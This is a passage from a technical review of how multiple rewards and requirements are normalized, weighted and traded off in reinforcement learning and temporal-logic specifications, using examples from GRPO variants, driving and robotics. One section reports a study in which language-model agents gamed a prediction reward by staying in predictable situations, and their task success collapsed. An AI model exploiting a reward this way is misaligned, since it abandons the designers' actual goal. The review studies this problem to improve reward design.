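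*PackFlow* (Subramanian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to propose crystal structures, using rewards based on the energy of each structure and the forces on its atoms. Because these quantities have different physical units, it normalizes the two rewards separately before weighting them. With all the weight on forces, the rate of overlapping atoms was 1.53 percent and the distance from the real structure was 0.284. With all the weight on energy, the figures were 1.71 percent and 0.277, and with equal weights they were 1.62 percent and 0.278. The differences are small, but the overlap rate rose as weight moved from forces to energy, so the choice of weights still had an effect after normalization. The experiment did not test adding the raw rewards.

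Normalizing each reward separately is now easy to adopt because the training library TRL offers it as a setting, with a list of weights (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

### Changing the size of the update but not the balance

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sum of rewards and changes only what GRPO divides it by. The method starts from the fact that the variance of a total is the sum of the variances and covariances of its parts. One widely spread reward can supply nearly all of that variance.

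In one example, four attempts each receive three rewards. The first two rewards are almost duplicates, with a correlation of 0.98, and the third has a correlation of only 0.11 with each of them. But the third reward's variance is 14.17 and the total covariance is 15.55, so that variance alone makes up 91.1 percent of the total.

CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with the corresponding correlation, which has no unit:

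advantage = (total reward − average total) / √(sum of all correlations).

In the example, GRPO divides by 3.94 and CorrGRPO by 2.32, so every advantage is 1.7 times as large under CorrGRPO. The order of the four attempts and the ratios between their advantages stay the same, so the third reward still determines which attempts the model should imitate.

The correlation of each reward with the resulting advantage makes this clearer.

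| Method | First reward | Second reward | Third reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| CorrGRPO | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Each reward normalized first | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

Normalizing each reward separately shifts control to the two near-duplicate rewards. Equal standard deviations do not guarantee equal influence, because rewarding almost the same thing twice gives it almost twice the weight. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) also addresses this problem.

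Hu and colleagues keep the sum unchanged to preserve the designer's weights. Their programming task has seven rewards, with weights from 0.05 for correct format to 0.60 for passing every test. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average pass rate over four benchmarks was 47.3 percent with GRPO, 48.9 with GDPO and 51.5 with CorrGRPO. CorrGRPO also had the highest average with the three smaller models, leading GRPO by 0.8 to 2.3 points.

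Better use of correlations may not fully explain CorrGRPO's results. If only one reward varies within a group, the sum of correlations is 1, and CorrGRPO only subtracts the average. A small difference in reward then produces a small update, whereas GRPO scales small and large differences to the same size. The comparisons with GRPO and GDPO do not separate the effect of this scaling from the effect of using correlations. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 also makes every advantage ten times as large in CorrGRPO, but leaves the advantages unchanged in GRPO.

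### When normalization erases a choice

A designer may make a reward small on purpose. For example, a robot designer might multiply an energy penalty by 0.01 so that it matters only when two movements are otherwise equally good. Normalizing that penalty separately cancels the factor of 0.01 and makes the penalty vary as much as the main reward.

Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) avoid separate normalization for this reason in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*. Their method estimates an advantage for each reward, subtracts its average, and divides all the advantages by the standard deviation of their sum. If two uncorrelated advantages have standard deviations of 5 and 1, this changes them to 0.98 and 0.20. Separate normalization would make both equal to 1.

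Another method gives the main task priority over secondary rewards, such as one for saving energy. It removes the part of a secondary reward's update that would work against the main task, and the amount it removes does not depend on the scale of the task reward. The method outperformed a standard algorithm by an average of 4.6 percent on 13 simulated robot tasks. Because the standard algorithm also preserves the ratios between rewards, this result supports resolving conflicts but does not test whether preserving ratios is better than normalizing them away.

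Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found that ordinary GRPO can also cancel the effect of a coefficient. A language model performed household tasks in a text simulation and earned 10 for success and 0 for failure. Wang added a reward for getting better at predicting the next observation. This reward could add at most its coefficient, usually 0.1, over a whole attempt.

Suppose all four attempts in a group fail, as is common early in training, and their prediction scores improve by 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. With a coefficient λ, the rewards are 0, 0.2λ, 0.4λ and 0.6λ. Their standard deviation is also proportional to λ, so dividing by it cancels the coefficient. The advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 whether λ is 0.1 or 0.01. The coefficient works as intended when some attempts succeed. If the first attempt had succeeded and λ were 0.1, its advantage would be 1.73 and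 the others' would all be close to −0.58.

Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages in failed groups ranged from 7.2 to 9.1, with no trend. These are larger than the advantages in the example because Wang's software normalizes over every step of every attempt. Training collapsed each time. The agents learned to predict their observations perfectly by staying in predictable situations, and their success rate fell to 0 or 1 percent, compared with about 50 percent without the added reward.

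When Wang subtracted the average but did not divide by the standard deviation, success recovered to 51.6 percent. It was 52.6 percent under the same conditions without the added reward, so predicting observations had not helped. Normalizing the two rewards separately and then applying the coefficient prevented the collapse, but the agents succeeded in only 27.9 and 32.1 percent of test games in two runs, compared with 42.9 and 40.7 percent for comparable agents without the added reward.

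Wang trained most variants only once. The total rewards also included a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, and the smallest prediction reward may not have outweighed it, but agents with that penalty alone never collapsed. Replacing the prediction reward with random noise of the same variance reduced success to 23.4 percent without a collapse, so both the reward's variance and the agents' ability to raise it mattered.

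Enlarging small reward differences is risky in general. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the error in GRPO's updates has a lower limit, which rises as the spread of the rewards shrinks. But enlarging the differences can also help a model learn a small reward that matters. In Liu and colleagues' tool-use task, the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. GRPO without division by the standard deviation produced no correctly formatted answers, while ordinary GRPO reached 76 percent. Without the division, the model may have learned little from groups whose answers differed only in format.

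Practitioners have also reported problems with separate normalization. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes four failed variants of GDPO and warns that normalizing every reward dilutes the signal for correctness. One run crashed and another ran out of memory, so the failures may have had several causes. *What Broke & Why* recommends granting secondary rewards only when the answer is correct, the condition that worked for Liu and colleagues.

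### Standard deviations measured before training

Part of the problem comes from recalculating the scale as the model changes. As answers become more alike, the standard deviation of their rewards shrinks, and each remaining difference counts for more. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, instead measure each reward's average and standard deviation once, on answers from the model before reinforcement learning. They use these values throughout training and limit each normalized reward to a range such as −5 to 5.

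Suppose the style scores had a standard deviation of 2.24 before training and later have one of only 0.1 within a group. Normalizing within the group would enlarge that to 1, whereas dividing by the frozen value of 2.24 reduces it to about 0.04 and keeps the exchange rate between rewards fixed.

The starting model then determines how much each reward counts relative to the others. If it produces a required format in only 1 percent of answers, the standard deviation is about 0.1, and an answer in that format gets a normalized score of nearly 10, which the limit reduces to 5. A reward can therefore have a large influence because the starting model rarely earned it. Ichihara and colleagues add that the statistics differ between types of text, so values measured on one type may not suit another.

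Freezing the values does not prevent the cancellation that Wang found. Xu and colleagues add up their normalized rewards and apply GRPO to the total. If only one reward varies within a group, GRPO divides by the weighted reward's spread, which cancels the weight.

One scheme kept adjusting the weights so that every reward contributed the same share of the total. Formatting improved quickly, so the scheme lowered the weight on formatting and raised the weight on harder skills. The model's formatting then got worse, the weight on it rose again, and the cycle repeated. A second scheme gave more weight to rewards on which the model was weak or uncertain, and less to redundant ones. On 100 difficult medical questions, doctors found 21 severe errors from the model trained with the first scheme and 9 from the model trained with the second. Both schemes used frozen values, so this comparison does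 not test the effect of freezing.

### When a designer's weights survive

The table compares the methods when a designer gives reward *k* a weight *w*. Within the group, *s* is the standard deviation of that reward before weighting, and *S* is the standard deviation of the weighted total. The middle column shows how much one more unit of the reward adds to an answer's advantage if the group's averages and standard deviations stay the same.

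| Method | Added advantage | Does a change of unit alter the balance between rewards? |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | *w*/*S* | Yes |
| Subtracting the average only | *w* | Yes |
| Ratio-preserving normalization | *w*/*S* | Yes |
| CorrGRPO | *w*/√(sum of correlations) | Yes |
| Separate normalization, weights applied before | 1/*s* | No |
| Separate normalization, weights applied after | *w*/*s* | No |

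*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) notes that multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change its normalized value, so weights that a designer applies before normalizing each reward separately always cancel. Under GRPO, the ratios between the weights still have an effect, except in groups where only one reward varies.

A weight applied after normalization multiplies a reward measured in standard deviations. Suppose the designer gives correctness a weight of 3 in the four-answer example. If the weight is applied before normalization, normalization cancels it and the advantages remain −0.34, 0.55, −0.55 and 0.34. If it is applied afterwards, the advantages become 1.66, 2.55, −2.55 and −1.66 (before any final scaling), so both correct answers rank above both wrong ones.

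The exchange rate between correctness and style still changes from one question to the next. With a weight of 3, a correct answer is worth 13.4 style points when half the answers are correct. If 15 of 16 are correct and style varies by the same amount, it is worth 27.7. A weight applied after normalization therefore cannot set a fixed exchange rate, such as 10 style points for a correct answer. To do that, the designer would have to use raw rewards or frozen standard deviations.

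Normalizing each reward separately within a group of answers can give one reward strict priority over another. A correctness reward of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so in a group with both correct and wrong answers, the normalized gap between them is at least 2. The normalized style scores of *n* answers can differ by at most √(2*n*). Any weight on correctness above √(*n*/2) therefore ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, whatever the units of the style score. The threshold is 1.4 for groups of 4 and 2.8 for groups of 16. If all the answers are correct or all are wrong, the style score alone determines the ranking, whatever the weight on correctness.

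## Evidence on whether the tradeoffs match what designers want

A change of unit can change what an agent learns, but this is a problem only if the designer would object to the result. Few designers have a number in mind for how many metres of gap they would trade for one m/s of speed, so a practical way to test their intent is to show them the behaviour their specification leads to and ask whether they endorse the tradeoff.

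### Reading the exchange rate off a specification

*Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much one objective must gain to compensate for a loss on another. A specification with two requirements joined by "and" contains such a trade-off even if nobody stated it. To find it, a designer can write each margin with its unit and check which amounts count as equal. For the car, one m/s of speed counts the same as one metre of gap, or 3.6 metres if the specification gives speed in km/h.

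These numbers are easier to judge by comparing two behaviours that receive the same score. At 22 m/s the car follows at 46 metres, with margins of 2 m/s for speed and 16 metres for distance. At 29 m/s it follows at 32 metres, with margins of 9 m/s and 2 metres. Both behaviours score 2 when speed is in m/s and distance is in metres, so a designer who endorses that exchange rate should not mind which one the car adopts. But the slower car is 2.1 seconds behind the car ahead, and the faster one is only 1.1 seconds behind. A designer who clearly prefers the slower car does not endorse the exchange rate. With speed in km/h the scores are 7.2 and 2, which happens to match this designer's preference.

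### How many kilometres a collision is worth

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar test to published rewards for simulated driving. These rewards were mostly weighted sums, not formal specifications, but they also combine quantities in different units. The paper reviewed 19 publications and studied ten closely. Nine of the ten gave enough information to compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total reward.

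They then calculated how often a car could crash before driving scored no better than staying parked. Suppose a successful 10-kilometre trip earns 10, a crash halfway earns −90 and staying parked earns 0. Driving and parking score the same on average when nine trips succeed for every one that ends in a crash, which is one collision every 95 kilometres. Under this reward function, driving scores higher than parking for any car that crashes less often.

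For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the collision rate of 16- and 17-year-old Americans driving while legally drunk. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions scored driving above not driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers.

Some of the designers may have kept the collision penalty low on purpose, because an agent that crashes constantly at first might otherwise learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. One of the nine reward functions was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. Still, the other designers probably would not have endorsed these exchange rates if they had seen them in kilometres per collision.

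Knox and colleagues suggest using money as a common unit. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million, which makes removing a one-in-a-million risk of death worth $11.60. To price a metre of gap, a designer would have to estimate how much it reduces the risk of a crash. The estimate might be wrong, but others could check it, and recording the gap in centimetres would not change its dollar value.

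### Tuning by trial and error

All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by hand until the trained agent behaved well. Trial and error could in principle correct a bad exchange rate, because the designer sees its consequences. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this process works. Of the 24 practitioners surveyed, 92 percent had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

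They also asked 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning to design a reward for a simple task. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its goal is to spend as many steps as possible without being hungry. Each participant chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

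For 53 percent of participants, the best policy under their final reward failed to achieve the goal in at least one grid layout. One participant assigned a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The ranking is plausible, but the best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at almost every step. Most participants (83 percent) ranked conditions this way, while only 30 percent mentioned how rewards add up over time.

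The study shows that even trained people can choose numbers that each look sensible but together produce behaviour they do not want. It does not measure mistakes about units, because the task involved no physical units and the participants knew the goal exactly. Designers of real robots also have to deal with units, usually without an agreed measure of success.

Another experiment by Booth and colleagues shows how watching an agent can mislead a designer. They trained agents with the same reward but different discount factors, which set how much later rewards count. With a factor of 0.8, the agents avoided hunger for an average of about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps. With 0.99, the average was about 13,000. A designer who saw only the second result might change the reward even though the problem was in the learning algorithm.

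### People adjust weights too little when ranges change

Decision analysts have studied a closely related problem since the 1970s. They often score options with a weighted sum after scaling each attribute so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 10. One scaled point equals a tenth of the attribute's range, so the attribute's weight should be proportional to that range. If the apartments on a list differ in rent by $100 instead of $1,000, the weight on rent should be a tenth as large relative to the other weights.

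*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) illustrates the problem with a car buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $16,100, $16,000 and $15,900. Scaling stretches this $200 difference across the full ten points, so the buyer's weights imply that the 4 miles per gallon between the most and least efficient cars are worth only $29. The table shows the totals calculated from Monat's figures. An index of 1 means the buyer adjusts the weights fully for the ranges, and 0 means no adjustment.

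| Adjustment index | Accord ($16,100) | Saturn ($16,000) | Cavalier ($15,900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| 0.62 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The Cavalier is the worst car, or tied for worst, on everything except price, yet it ranks first unless the buyer adjusts the weights by more than 0.62.

Most people adjust their weights for attribute ranges less than they should. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), von Nitzsch and Weber tested two ways of obtaining weights, and people adjusted too little with both. Monat reports an average adjustment index of 0.34 for both their study and Gedenk and Sattler (2005). Beattie and Baron (1991) found no adjustment in five of six experiments. Goldstein (1990), by contrast, found an adjustment that Monat describes as relatively high.

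The index depends heavily on how the analyst asks the question. Fischer compared three methods in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995). The index was 0.12 when people stated how important each attribute was, 0.62 when they judged how much it mattered to move from an attribute's worst value to its best, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when they traded one attribute directly against another.

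People who do not adjust their weights may have a sensible reason. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, concluded from two experiments that people already have plausible ranges in mind and see no need to change their weights when the list of options changes. Monat therefore recommends scales with fixed endpoints that the decision maker chooses, such as $4,000 and $6,000 for a television, regardless of what the models in the shop cost.

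These experiments used weighted sums, and the participants were not engineers writing specifications. But a designer who weights normalized margins has to make the same adjustment. When the robot from the earlier example moves from a track of length 10 to a hall of length 100, the designer has to multiply its position weight by ten to keep the exchange rate the same. The experiments suggest that many designers would leave the weight unchanged or change it too little, and that showing them pairs of behaviours would work better than asking which requirement is more important.

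### Weights inside the formula

*Specifying User Preferences Using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2020) lets the designer attach a positive weight to each part of a formula. The weights change the score but not the conditions for satisfying the formula. To score an "and", the method divides each weight by the sum of the weights to get each requirement's share *s*. It then multiplies positive margins by 1 − *s* and negative margins by *s*, and takes the minimum of the results.

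In classical robustness, making a margin's numbers larger has opposite effects on satisfied and violated requirements. Using different multipliers above and below zero solves this problem. Suppose the designer makes the car's gap twice as important as its speed. The extra weight widens the gap in both of the following cases. When the required gap is 30 metres, the best speed falls from 26.67 to 25 m/s and the gap margin rises from 6.67 to 10 metres. When the required gap is 60 metres and the car cannot meet both requirements, the best speed falls from 16.67 to 16 m/s and the shortfall in the gap falls from 3.33 to 2 metres.

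The weights still multiply raw margins, so "twice as important" means something different in each set of units. The next table uses the same weights throughout, with a required gap of 30 metres.

| Units used | Best speed (m/s) | Speed margin (m/s) | Gap margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| m/s and metres | 25.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| km/h and metres | 22.17 | 2.17 | 15.65 |
| m/s and centimetres | 29.90 | 9.90 | 0.20 |

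In the last row, the car keeps only 20 centimetres of slack on the requirement that the designer marked as more important.

The effect of a weight also depends on the number of other requirements. If one requirement has a weight of 2 and nine others each have a weight of 1, the shares are 2/11 and 1/11, and a violation of the first counts twice as much as an equal violation of another. But when all ten hold, the multipliers are 9/11 and 10/11, so if they all conflict, the first gets a margin only 11 percent larger than the others. A designer who reads the weight as "twice as important" would probably not expect this.

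Mehdipour and colleagues also define a version that, when all the margins are positive, raises each to the power of its share and multiplies the results. As with other products, changing the units doesn't change how it ranks behaviours that satisfy every requirement. If any requirement fails, the score becomes a weighted sum of the shortfalls, and changing the units can change the ranking.

### Learning the weights from comparisons

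People are better at comparing outcomes than at stating weights, so one approach is to calculate the weights from their comparisons. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) tried this in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, with eight people and two simulated driving scenes, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. For each scene, each participant chose the better drive in each of 50 pairs. Every drive obeyed the traffic rule for its scene.

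For each participant, the researchers tried 1,000 random sets of weights on 35 pairs, selected a set that matched the participant's choices well, and tested it on the other 15 pairs. The table shows how often each method predicted the participant's choice. The two comparison methods learned from general features of the drives, including their unweighted robustness.

| Method | Stop sign | Pedestrian crossing |
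|---|---|---|
| Weighted STL | 77.0% | 91.4% |
| Bradley–Terry model | 75.7% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% |

The differences between methods are small for eight participants. Weighted STL has a clearer advantage in that positive weights cannot change the sign of a score, so a drive that breaks the rule never ranks above one that obeys it. For one participant, the researchers trained the other two methods only on lawful drives, then tested them on pairs in which one drive obeyed the rule and the other broke it. The methods ranked the lawful drive higher in 40 and 31 percent of pairs.

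Learned weights can also correct for an unsuitable unit, because in this version each weight multiplies its part of the formula, as a change of unit does. If someone switches speed from m/s to km/h, dividing the speed's weight by 3.6 restores every score, and learning from the same comparisons can find the new weight. The search may become harder, though. If one requirement's weight must be less than a hundredth of another's, only about 5 in 1,000 pairs of weights drawn at random between 0 and 1 will qualify.

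A simple multiplier can have the opposite of its intended effect, a drawback that the 2020 version avoids. Suppose the learner multiplies the gap margin by 0.5 because a passenger likes long gaps. With a required gap of 30 metres, the best speed falls to 25 m/s and the gap margin rises to 10 metres, as the passenger wants. But with a required gap of 60 metres, the best speed rises from 16.67 to 17.5 m/s and the shortfall grows from 3.33 to 5 metres. Comparisons among lawful drives do not reveal this problem, because it occurs only when the car cannot satisfy every requirement.

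The weights may also capture preferences about timing. Weighted STL gives separate weights to different moments, so some of the accuracy could come from learning that a participant likes early braking. The experiment does not separate these timing preferences from how participants trade one quantity off against another.

Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) replaced random guessing with an exact optimization method in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*. In a navigation task with five pairs of trajectories, reversing one answer changed the robot's route. The method therefore responds to preferences, but a single careless answer can have a large effect.

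They also learned weights from the results of Formula 1 races at Monza in 2021, 2022 and 2024, and used them to rank the drivers in the 2025 race. The formula covered starting position, lap times, pit stops, the time gap to the car in front, and laps completed. Because these quantities differ by orders of magnitude, they first scaled each to run from 0 to 1 within each year. The learned formula ordered 81.7 percent of pairs of drivers correctly when they left out cars that did not start or finish, and 85.3 percent when they included those cars.

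They interpret the weights as showing which parts of a race matter most, and starting position ranks first when they exclude cars that did not start or finish. That ranking depends on the scaling, because one slow pit stop can stretch the range of pit times and change the weight pit times need. Weights also cannot make up for a missing requirement. Without lap times in the formula, accuracy with all cars included was 90.2 percent on the training races but only 64.7 percent on the 2025 race.

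### Priorities instead of exchange rates

A designer can avoid exchange rates between requirements by putting them in order of priority. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) developed this approach for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority, and each rule has a measure of how badly a trajectory violates it. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives examples of rules, such as keeping clear of pedestrians, staying in lane, obeying the speed limit and reaching the goal.

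*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) defines trajectory x as at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-priority rule less. The comparison depends only on which trajectory violates each rule more, so the units used to measure violations don't affect the result when the rules are in a strict order.

In the car example with a required gap of 60 metres, the best speed is 15 m/s if the gap has priority and 20 m/s if speed has priority, whatever the units. No strict priority order selects a speed in between. If the gap has priority, a car that drives at 15.005 m/s and misses the required gap by 1 centimetre ranks below a car that stands still. Few designers would endorse that ranking, especially if the sensor cannot measure the gap to the nearest centimetre.

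Ignoring small differences to fix this problem can make the ranking circular. Suppose three trajectories violate the higher rule by 0, 0.6 and 1.2 centimetres and the lower rule by 3, 2 and 1 metres, and the designer treats differences of less than 1 centimetre in the higher rule as ties. The second trajectory then beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third. Relaxing the higher rule itself by 1 centimetre avoids the circularity, but a tiny violation beyond the new limit is still decisive.

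Rulebooks can also give several rules the same priority. In *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), when two trajectories both violate rules of the same highest priority, the one with the smaller maximum violation score ranks higher. If one of those rules is measured in metres and another in metres per second, the tradeoff between them again depends on how their scores are scaled. A rulebook can instead leave two rules unordered, but if each trajectory is better on one of the rules, neither ranks higher, and a learning agent needs another way to choose.

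### Acceptable behaviour and preferred behaviour

Some of these difficulties disappear if a specification describes only what is acceptable. On this view, a designer who asks for a speed of over 20 m/s and a gap of over 30 metres should be equally content with 20.01 m/s and 29.95 m/s. If 10 centimetres of slack is too little, the designer should have asked for a longer gap. The choice of units would then be harmless whenever the requirements are compatible and training finds the behaviour with the highest robustness.

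Researchers often measure success by counting violations. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts designed driving rewards over four rounds. Since nobody knew the true reward, the researchers counted seven kinds of violation, including collisions and driving off the track. These counts can reveal unacceptable driving, but not whether an extra metre of gap was worth the loss of speed.

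A stricter requirement narrows the tradeoff but does not remove it. Raising the car's required gap to 40 metres limits its speed to between 20 and 25 m/s, and the units still determine which of those speeds is best. The stricter requirement is also harder to meet in bad conditions. If traffic shortens the gap by 10 metres at every speed, the car can no longer both exceed 20 m/s and keep a 40-metre gap, although it could still meet the original specification.

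The driving study by Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues is the most direct evidence that people care about choices among acceptable behaviours. Participants had to choose even if they had no preference, but random choices could not have been predicted better than chance, and the learned weights predicted 77 and 91 percent of the choices. The learned weights also matched the choices better than unweighted robustness did, which suggests that the raw margins did not reflect what the participants wanted. However, the participants were judging rides, not specifications they had written. When the researchers repeated the stop-sign questions, some participants answered less consistently than others, and every method predicted those participants' choices less well. They may have found many of the drives about equally good.

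When a system cannot meet every requirement, classifying behaviours as acceptable or unacceptable gives no guidance, because every option is unacceptable. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a car that can reach its destination only by driving through a blocked area or leaving its lane. Both routes violate the specification, but a designer would hardly be indifferent between them. Knox and colleagues likewise assume that people would rather have a car stay parked than crash, although it fails to reach its destination either way. Qian and Mitsch also wanted to penalize some violations of their monitor more heavily than others.
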